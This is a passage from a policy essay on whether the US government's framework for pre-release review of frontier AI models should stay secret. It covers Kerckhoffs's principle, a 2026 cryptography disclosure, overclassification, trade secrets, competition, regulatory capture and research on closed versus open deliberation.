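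Test tasks meet the conditions fairly well because testers can replace them between models. The rules do not, because each developer repeats the process with every major model, its employees learn how the process works, and some of them will move to other companies.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

An older rule supports the same division. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army that gives the same equipment to thousands of people will sooner or later lose some of it, and that replacing every cipher device takes far longer than choosing a new key.

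In a review framework, the design consists of the steps, the deadlines, the duties of each side and the offices involved. The test tasks, the passwords and the location of a submitted model correspond to the key. Several companies already know the design, so a framework whose safety depends on hiding it from adversaries is already fragile, whether or not anyone publishes the design.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a capability test has no clean boundary between design and key. Cryptographers can study a good cipher's published design for years and gain confidence that the key alone keeps messages safe. But someone who knew only the categories of tasks in a capability test could still work out which abilities the testers had overlooked. Kerckhoffs also did not hold that hiding a design is always useless. A government that discovered a weakness in its storage rules would have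 good reason to keep the weakness secret until it had fixed the rules.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In December, the government and two developers had to decide how much to publish about a dangerous discovery. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice, which revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptographic systems.

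Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies advised everyone to follow the NSA's guidance, and said they would move their own systems earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

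The four premises fit the methods well. A working attack on deployed cryptography would be immediately useful to spies and criminals, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. Nobody has published the attack. Defenders have little need of it, because they can switch to standards that NIST has already issued, and a hospital can do that without knowing how the attack works. Finally, the companies limited the secrecy by disclosing that the problem exists and what to do about it.

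Their statement also gives a reason the secrecy can only be temporary. Laboratories outside the United States also do this research, and if two companies could find weaknesses independently, a third may do so too. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expected attacks to improve. Secrecy gives defenders a head start of unknown length. The companies set a date for moving their own systems but none for publishing the methods, so outsiders have no assurance that the secrecy will end when it is no longer needed.

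Even this limited secrecy caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" that filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days. Some people confused the secret findings with papers on post-quantum algorithms that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that panic would lead to a hurried changeover, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

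The official advice also gave experts clues about the secret. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographer's technical sense. Soghoian collected both accounts, and neither is confirmed. An intelligence service can read the same advice, so the names of the algorithms may be harder to protect than the methods. The names would also be more useful to defenders, who could replace the weakest systems first.

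Secrecy also makes it harder to check the reassurance that there is no immediate threat, because outsiders cannot test or review an attack while the method is secret. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written about earlier discoveries, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can test the code once its discoverers share it. A subtler attack, which only speeds up breaking a cipher, may need a formal proof and human experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

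One remedy would be to brief a small group of independent experts. Twenty-one cryptographers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, announced such a group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, in late November, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. It will assess discoveries and advise on how to disclose them and whom to notify. Its independence could suffer if members had to accept official secrecy to do this work. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings are sworn to silence and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

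Anthropic had published details of less dangerous attacks before it withheld this one, whose target much of the internet depended on. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

That reasoning does not apply to the rules for handling findings. An attack method stays dangerous until people replace the vulnerable system, but a rule about whom to notify, how fast and who decides on publication does not give anyone a way into it. The joint statement itself outlined how the findings were handled, including the early report to the government and the restrictions on access.

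The government has also published rules for handling very sensitive flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House released in 2017, agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found or keep it for their own use. Individual decisions can remain secret. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Because the charter is public, others can check that criticism against it.

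### Trusting officials who know more

Defenders of secrecy can answer that outsiders lack the knowledge to run these tests. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA describes classification decisions as made by subject-matter experts with authority from the president. These experts may know what an adversary has already learned, and therefore which harmless-looking detail would reveal something sensitive when combined with it. They can also release a withheld document later, but they cannot take back one they have released. On this view, the framework's leaked terms could be sensitive even though they look harmless.

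The argument has force, and the cryptography case supports it. In November, officials knew that some deployed encryption had a newly discovered weakness, and the public could not have known. Tsai quotes British cybersecurity officials, who then confirmed that the discovery existed, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote that his company had been briefed and that the discovery was "a big deal".

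The reply to this argument is that governments habitually restrict information that does not need it. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers would endanger national security by printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the Washington Post in 1989, he admitted that he had seen no trace of a threat from their publication. He attributed "massive overclassification" mainly to fear of embarrassment, though he allowed that short-term secrecy might be justified during negotiations and for details of weapons.

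Others with access to secrets have reached similar conclusions. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a government body that reviews refusals to declassify, has historically released at least part of most documents it has ruled on. Officials overclassify partly because they can lose their careers for releasing a damaging secret but rarely face any consequences for classifying a harmless document.

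These findings show that a classification marking is weak evidence of danger and needs support from someone with no stake in keeping the document secret. They do not give the odds that a particular document from 2026 is harmless. Haave was estimating, Griswold had the benefit of hindsight, and the appeals panel sees only documents whose classification somebody thought worth challenging, many of them old.

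Intelligence agencies have a further conflict of interest, because they both protect systems and break into them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the December weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. If so, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a hurried changeover, but there is no public evidence that the NSA knew. Soghoian proposes that people from outside the intelligence agencies help decide whether to keep such a weakness secret, which would be reasonable whether or not the NSA knew.

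The claim that releasing the framework would cause grave damage rests on the word of the government withholding it. A judge or a congressional committee could examine the claim by reading the framework's seven pages in private.

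## Trade secrets and fair competition

Developers have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. A pre-release review gives outsiders access to a product that was expensive to train and has not yet earned anything. Some of those outsiders may later work for a competitor.

### What a developer risks in a review

A developer's worst loss would be its model's weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it, and the developer could never recover the copy. Testers can reduce this risk by sending questions to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Even then, someone could save many of the answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation.

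Leaks of training methods are harder to detect, because methods are ideas. An official who learns that a certain kind of training data made a model much better at programming will still know it after moving to another company. A rival could hardly sell a stolen model openly, but it could use a stolen method and no one could prove where it came from.

A review also reveals the developer's release schedule, since the government gets access shortly before trusted partners do. A competitor that knew the date could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices the week before. If the developer is publicly traded, an official could also profit from the information.

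A competitor could use the names of preview customers to decide whom to approach. Details of known flaws, such as wording that gets past the model's refusals, would help attackers, and rivals could mention the flaws in sales meetings.

These secrets keep their value for different lengths of time. A release date is worthless after the launch, but a training method may stay valuable for several generations of models.

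### Whether confidentiality makes developers share more

The usual argument for commercial confidentiality is that companies would share less with regulators without it. Suppose a review would bring a developer technical feedback and official goodwill worth $20 million, and a leak would cost it $1 billion. The developer should take part only if it puts the chance of a leak below 2%. Access logs, non-disclosure duties and penalties for officials who leak lower that chance. Without them, developers might show the government fewer models or explain less about how they work.

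This argument is most convincing where sharing is voluntary, because a worried developer can decline. Consistent with the argument, developers have given unreleased models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, under agreements whose text remains unpublished. But no one has tried the same arrangement with weaker confidentiality, so we cannot tell from this record how much the secrecy contributed. Any developer also had reason to cooperate, whatever the confidentiality terms, after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

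Some developers seem to mind delayed releases more than the risk of exposing trade secrets. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five large companies. Meta rejects pre-release review and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Yet it proposes to give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff. That could reveal more about Meta's methods than a test of the finished model would. However, a public proposal commits Meta to little, and it might ask for strict confidentiality before acting on it.

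When the law requires developers to share information, the government has less need to offer secrecy in exchange. Anthropic has proposed a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Such an agency could demand a model even if the developer didn't trust it. It would still depend on the developer's goodwill for any information the law didn't require, and a nervous company could choose to answer only the exact question asked or keep fewer written records.

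A developer also has a better claim to protection when the government compels it to disclose its secrets. Unlike a developer that volunteers, it has not accepted any risk of a leak, and the government ought to keep those secrets safe.

### Company information and government rules

All of this concerns what a developer provides for the review, rather than the framework itself. Officials wrote the framework, and its seven pages on how the government reviews models need not contain any company's weights, methods or release plans. If the text included details about a developer's systems from its comments on the draft, officials could remove that passage. US information law makes a similar distinction, with a separate exemption for confidential commercial information.

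Publishing the rules could even make developers more willing to share. A small laboratory deciding whether to submit a model would want to know who can see it, how long the government keeps it and what happens if it leaks. The order left those terms to the framework, which the laboratory cannot read, so the terms cannot reassure it.

The names of trusted partners are harder to classify. If a developer picks its own preview customers, the list is ordinary business information. But if officials choose or approve the partners, the list also records a government decision about who gets a valuable product first, and the developer's claim to confidentiality has to be weighed against the interests of everyone left out.

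### The advantage of reading the rules first

Critics of the secrecy argue that it distorts competition. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* treats the review as a compliance cost that developers can reduce if they know the requirements in advance. A company that has seen the framework can prepare the paperwork, assign staff and finish training early enough to leave time for the tests, while others must guess, or ask the government about their models and wait for an answer.

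Companies that comment on a draft can also influence what it requires, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the chance to do so with the framework. A strict storage standard, for example, might require no changes from a company that already meets it but take a start-up months to satisfy.

Reading the text has probably given the companies at the August briefing only a modest advantage so far, since they could not take copies away. The reported terms do not all favour the largest closed developers, because open-weight developers are exempt from a delay that closed rivals may face. Influence over the terms could matter for longer, as later versions are likely to build on this text.

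Secrecy also affects companies that build products on frontier models. Two business founders gave sworn statements in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit. One of these, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), describes how Legion, a small company that makes litigation software, lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without notice on 12 June. Two of its engineers were using the model at the time, and Rothrock had four large projects under way. Legion sued the government on 23 June, and a week later the government withdrew its directive, which had been in place for 18 days.

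According to Rothrock, switching models sets development back by weeks because Legion tunes its software to a particular model's behaviour. Legion is considering whether to take engineers off product work to build a fallback, and the right choice depends on when the government would intervene again. All of Legion's developers except Rothrock are in Canada, so the company also wants to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality.

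Rothrock's account is good evidence that sudden intervention hurts small firms, but weaker evidence about the framework. The government suspended Fable 5 under its export-control powers seven weeks before officials finished the framework, and it would keep those powers even if it published the full text. Legion might read all seven pages and still not know whether a model could become unavailable overnight.

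The investor Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, made the broader claim that secret rules favour established companies over new ones, because start-ups have no government-relations departments and investors cannot assess rules they cannot read. Chavez contrasted such rules with European and American privacy laws, which were demanding but public. Entrepreneurs could therefore design businesses to meet them, and some founded companies to help others comply.

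Chavez said the June suspension had hampered planning at companies backed by super{set}, Chavez's start-up studio. But Chavez named no company that failed or went unfunded because of the secrecy, and super{set} was about to finance two AI start-ups and form a third company. This is consistent with secrecy making investment riskier without stopping it. The full effect is difficult to measure because there would be no record of companies that were never founded.

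### The coalition letter of 9 September

Twenty-eight organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the competition argument in a letter to President Trump. The signatories rarely agree on technology policy. They include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, and Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more regulation. Consumer groups, open-government groups and an association of voice actors also signed. No AI developer did, so the letter is evidence only of what advocates think small laboratories need.

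The signatories asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They wrote that sharing it only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench those companies' models. The letter gives no example of a company that has lost business this way, but the framework was then less than six weeks old, so "may" is appropriate.

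The coalition also conceded that "there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. Since this allows for withholding test tasks and a developer's trade secrets, a defender of secrecy who wants to answer the letter has to explain why the rest of the document must stay secret too.

The Next Web suggests that inviting open-source developers to a briefing would resolve most of the competition complaint. Such invitations would put more developers on an equal footing, but they would not help Legion or Chavez's start-ups, which use frontier models rather than make them.

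### Regulatory capture and the evidence for it

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the companies it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep new competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to conditions in AI that favour capture, including rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know far more than the officials overseeing them. Officials who recognise the gaps in their knowledge ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

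*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. Groups outside the AI industry also have a motive to influence regulators. Universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies could all lose income to AI, and might press a regulator to hold it back. A secret rule would hide their influence as effectively as the AI industry's.

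*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry affects US rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which topics officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its management of the information that reaches policymakers.

The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. The coalition fears instead that rules will protect large developers from small ones. A voluntary framework could have both problems if it required little of its participants and still gave them a head start. However, the interviews record informed opinion, and 17 people agreeing that a channel exists does not show that a company used it to change a particular rule.

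*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) maps the industry's methods of influence and the narratives that support them. Some of its findings, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, are that former policymakers have gone on to advise or work for major AI companies, the companies have made large political donations, and some public officials have owned shares in companies they regulate. These well-known routes to influence show an opportunity for capture, but a researcher would still need to connect them to a decision they changed.

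*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies tell regulators in public. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

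Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, as one theory of capture holds. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the businesses' rate. Organisations of all types commonly cited their own work, and 38 of 779 commenters accounted for more than half of those self-citations.

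The result does not rule out regulatory capture by the industry, because a company with private access to officials may not need to support its public comments with many footnotes. Tran and colleagues note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. In the earlier research they review, some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while others found only weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

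The study was possible because agencies publish most of the comments they receive. No one can repeat it for the August framework, because outsiders don't know what the companies asked for, what officials changed in response, or whether the change served the companies at the public's expense. A researcher would need all three to show capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may suit a group that has not captured the regulator. The known facts are therefore consistent with both capture and an ordinary consultation in which officials took good technical advice.

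The large developers want different policies, so they cannot all have got what they wanted. Anthropic's proposed agency is incompatible with Meta's position, and Pielemeier and colleagues show that Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision.

### Early access as a commercial prize

The choice of trusted partners creates a more direct advantage, because a partner can use a covered model while its competitors wait. A bank may find flaws in its systems sooner, and a software company could build a better product. Rothrock says the newest generation of models can let Legion build a feature in days rather than weeks or months. If that is typical of small software firms, even two weeks of exclusive access would be valuable, and the order allows partners a longer head start.

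During the June suspension, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again before everyone else, according to press reports that both Rothrock and Chavez cite. Chavez adds that the government did not publish the annex that named them. Legion was not among them, and it does not know how officials chose them, whether any of its competitors were included, or how it could have applied.

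Security is a good reason to give some organisations early access to a model. A power company or hospital that can scan its systems before attackers get the model protects many other people, and any commercial benefit is a side effect. The justification is weaker for a partner that mainly wants to build products, and weaker still if its competitor runs equally important systems and has to wait.

The order lets developers and officials choose partners together, so either could show favouritism. A developer might prefer its biggest customers or its investors. Officials might prefer companies that support the administration, or leave out one that has criticised it. No public evidence shows that either group has done so. However, the secrecy that would hide favouritism also prevents officials from proving they chose fairly. Rothrock makes this point about the June episode, in which the capability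 that reportedly worried the government remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government may have had a sound reason to treat the two models differently, but the decision looked arbitrary to a customer.

Developers gain less from this arrangement than their partners do. Selling to a few dozen organisations brings in less money than a general release, which may be one reason OpenAI disliked its limited launch in June.

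### The planned industry standards body

Developers can also negotiate safety rules privately among themselves. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing a shared standards body before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a public proposal in July by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a mostly industry-funded body to test the most powerful models before release.

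*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that by late September the three companies planned to go ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

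The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. The comparison leaves out the important safeguard that FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes FINRA's proposed rules for public comment before they take effect. An AI body without government oversight would have no such outside check unless its founders created one.

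The companies had first wanted federal involvement. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If officials later adopt those standards, the three companies will have written much of a public rule before any public process begins.

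The new body would also decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that this will create a barrier to entry and keep competitors out of the drafting. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

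Companies can defend secrecy more easily in these talks than in the government's framework, because private firms have no general duty to publish their discussions and a draft standard that nobody has to follow does little harm. That defence weakens once customers, insurers or governments start to expect compliance.

### Few developers, small groups and antitrust law

Defenders of the closed process can reply that only a few companies build covered frontier models. Six signed the White House accord in September, and reporters named about as many at the August briefing. A start-up that will never train such a model loses nothing by not knowing how the government would store it. This is a fair answer to the claim that the secrecy shuts out every small AI company, but it doesn't address the concerns of firms that depend on covered models, or of a laboratory whose next model might be close to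 the classified threshold. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, more developers will cross it.

Early consultation also works better with a small group. Officials had 60 days to produce the framework and could not have negotiated the wording with hundreds of companies. That justifies consulting only a few, although officials could have included a small developer or a business that builds on other companies' models. The justification no longer applied once they finished the text on 31 July, because publishing it could not then delay the drafting.

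Antitrust law offers some protection against collusion by forbidding competitors to agree on prices or otherwise restrain trade. Companies may lobby the government together, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on release dates while doing so. Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create an exemption through Congress.

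The administration was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. A "moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

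Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents. Many wanted guidance from the agencies instead, such as the letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

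Antitrust law works only if someone finds out about an unlawful agreement. Subscribers or regulators who cannot see what competitors discussed will struggle to tell a safety standard from a pact to delay products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for their services. Public calls for a slowdown do not by themselves prove such an agreement.

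Competition law also gives officials a good reason to keep each developer's release plans and customer names from its rivals, because competitors who exchange such information can collude more easily. Officials can therefore justify meeting developers separately and keeping those discussions confidential. Publishing the framework would not undermine that protection, since competitors can read the rules without learning one another's plans.

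## Whether closed talks produce better agreements

Officials may also meet developers in private because people bargain more frankly when nobody else is listening. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. Meade and Stasavage, in an article on central banks, recount James Madison's view that full publicity would have made the delegates more reluctant to give their true opinions. But the delegates kept only their debates secret; they published the finished text at once, and the states argued over it before ratifying it. A good argument for private talks therefore does not necessarily justify withholding the text of the US framework.

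### Why negotiators want privacy

A negotiator often has to suggest a concession before knowing whether the other side will offer anything in return. An agency official might say that three weeks of testing would be enough if the developer supplied a version of the model without safeguards. In closed talks, the official can drop the idea if the developer refuses, whereas a public offer would become the agency's known position, and the next developer would start negotiating from three weeks.

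Privacy also makes it easier to admit weaknesses. An agency may want a long review because it has too few skilled testers, and a developer may want a short one because a rival is about to launch. If each side knew the other's problem, they might find a solution, such as lending the agency some engineers, but neither would want to describe its problem in front of reporters. People also change their minds more easily when nobody can quote what they said last week. US freedom of information law has an exemption for internal deliberation for similar reasons.

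In *Open-door or closed-door?*, the political scientist David Stasavage presents a formal model of negotiations in which each side's constituents are unsure whether their representative shares their interests. When constituents can watch the bargaining, a representative can prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even if a softer one would get them a better result. This posturing makes the talks more likely to fail. Stasavage accepts that openness also helps constituents hold their representatives to account.

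John Fingleton and Michael Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, but in their model constituents are unsure of the negotiator's skill rather than loyalty. A skilled negotiator can judge how much the other side will concede. In open talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to hide their lack of skill.

In *The wrong kind of transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2003) explains why watching an expert can make the expert's decisions worse. Prat distinguishes between seeing an expert's actions and seeing their results. Clients who watch every trade a fund manager makes may push the manager to buy whatever a good manager is supposed to buy, even when the manager's private information points the other way. The clients then get worse investments and find it harder to tell a good manager from a bad one. Seeing only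 the fund's returns does not create this pressure.

In an AI review, an official might know that two weeks is enough to test a particular kind of model, but demand six because the public expects a careful official to ask for more time. In Prat's model, watching what an agent does is harmful only under certain conditions, and transparency about decisions complements transparency about their results. An official who expects the public to learn how the reviews turned out has more reason to choose a period that works.

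### A worked example

Suppose an agency and a company are bargaining over how long the agency may test a new model. The agency would reject a review shorter than 20 days, and the company would reject one longer than 40. If each day above 20 is worth one point to the agency and each day below 40 is worth one point to the company, a 30-day review gives each side 10 points, and no deal gives both zero.

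The agency's negotiator can make a moderate demand or a tough one. The moderate demand leads to a 30-day review, which gives the agency 10 points. The tough demand has an even chance of winning a 36-day review, which gives the agency 16 points, or ending the talks, which gives it 0, so it is worth 8 points on average. In private, a negotiator who cares only about the agency's interests therefore chooses the moderate demand.

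When Congress and the press watch the talks, they cannot tell how long the company would wait, but they can hear whether the negotiator sounds tough. If a reputation for toughness is worth 4 points to the negotiator personally, the tough demand is now worth 12, so the negotiator makes it. Half of such talks fail. The agency's average result falls from 10 points to 8, and the company's from 10 to 2.

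The result depends on how much the audience rewards toughness. If a reputation for toughness were worth only 1 point to the negotiator, the tough demand would be worth 9 points, and the negotiator would still choose the moderate one.

Privacy can also lead to a bad agreement. Suppose the negotiator hopes to work for the company one day and accepts a 22-day review, which gives the agency 2 points and the company 18. If the agency publishes the agreement, Congress can ask why the review is so short, even without a record of who proposed what. Congress may never learn about the short review if the agency withholds the agreement. People could question the June order's cut from 90 days to 30 because the order was public and an earlier draft had circulated.

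### What publicity does to arguments

Two negotiators can also strike a deal that suits them both at others' expense. The World Trade Organization encourages governments to settle trade disputes through private consultations before a formal ruling, and evidence suggests that governments settle more often when they talk in private. But *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, which uses trade figures for individual products in disputes since 1995, argues that privacy also lets governments make deals that disadvantage other countries.

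Malis and Smith (2021) model another kind of private deal, in which a foreign power visits a government that faces a challenger at home. When the talks are closed, the challenger sees whether the visit happens but only sometimes learns what the government conceded for it. Under this partial secrecy, the two sides can trade the visit for a concession, and such trades always benefit the foreign power. A private AI agreement could work similarly if the public saw the company's executives at the White House but didn't know what each side had promised.

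Some political theorists argue that publicity also improves the reasons people give, an effect Jon Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Elster distinguished arguing, in which people try to persuade one another, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises. A company can hardly tell the public that it wants a short review because delays cost it money, so it might say instead that hospitals need the model quickly to repair their systems. Even if the company doesn't mean this, it will then find it awkward to refuse hospitals early access.

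Elster also saw the costs of publicity. He compared the closed American convention of 1787 with the French constituent assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of spectators. The French appealed to principle more but also grandstanded more, while the Americans often reasoned better and bargained harder.

Simone Chambers, another political theorist, warned that people in private may appeal to narrow interests that the others in the room share, while people in public may flatter the audience or give it shallow arguments. Chambers therefore did not treat either setting as always better, and was interested in combining them so that people could think aloud in private and then defend their conclusions in public.

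Daniel Naurin tested the theory on business lobbyists, who seem especially likely to drop high-minded arguments in private. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin 2007) contrasts two predictions about publicity. One is that it makes people argue with the public in mind instead of pursuing their own interests. The other is that it hinders problem-solving and drives groups further apart. For *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in different scenarios, then compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters.

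Naurin concluded that the theory overrates the good effects of publicity, and that even behind closed doors lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the place where they were lobbying. This makes sense if the official who receives a letter has to justify the decision to someone else, because a company's profits would be a weak justification. Developers may therefore appeal to the public interest in private talks too. But a deal can be bad even if the reasons given for it are good, and Naurin studied what lobbyists argued rather than whether the resulting policies were fair.

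### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how publicity changes discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff later erased the tapes, but did not know that the staff also kept typed transcripts.

In 1993 Congressman Henry Gonzalez pressed the Federal Reserve to be more open, and that October most members of its policy committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish existing transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chair at the time, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

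Researchers therefore have nearly word-for-word records of the same people before and after they learned the public would read their remarks. The change was also unexpected and came under outside pressure, so it was not a response to problems in the committee's own discussions.

For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and Stasavage read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members disagreed aloud less often after 1993, even after the researchers took economic conditions into account. The votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change. This supports the view that publication changed what members said.

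Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure many more features of the same discussions, from four years before the change to four years after it. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to identify the topics each member discussed. They also separated members' prepared views of the economy from the less scripted policy discussion that followed, in which members responded to the chair's proposal.

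After 1993, members used 53% more numbers when discussing the economy. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, which suggests longer speeches and less conversation.

These averages could partly reflect changes in the economy, or the Fed's decision to edit the later transcripts lightly. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed. Newer members should react more strongly to publicity because outsiders know less about their ability. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at a meeting equally.

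Newer members seemed to prepare more. Relative to experienced colleagues, they increased their use of numbers in the economic discussion by 48% of the earlier average and covered a wider range of topics. But they also became more cautious once the chair had spoken. In the policy discussion, their statements fell by 34% and their questions by 52% relative to experienced colleagues, and they became slightly less likely to voice dissent.

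To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members had more influence on their colleagues, including Greenspan, after 1993, which suggests that better preparation at least made up for the added conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure and does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

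Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to judge the recommendations themselves in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. They examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and built a model in which members have private information, personal leanings towards higher or lower rates, and a reputation to protect. They too found less disagreement with the chair after 1993. However, they estimated that publicity made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because members held back their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms.

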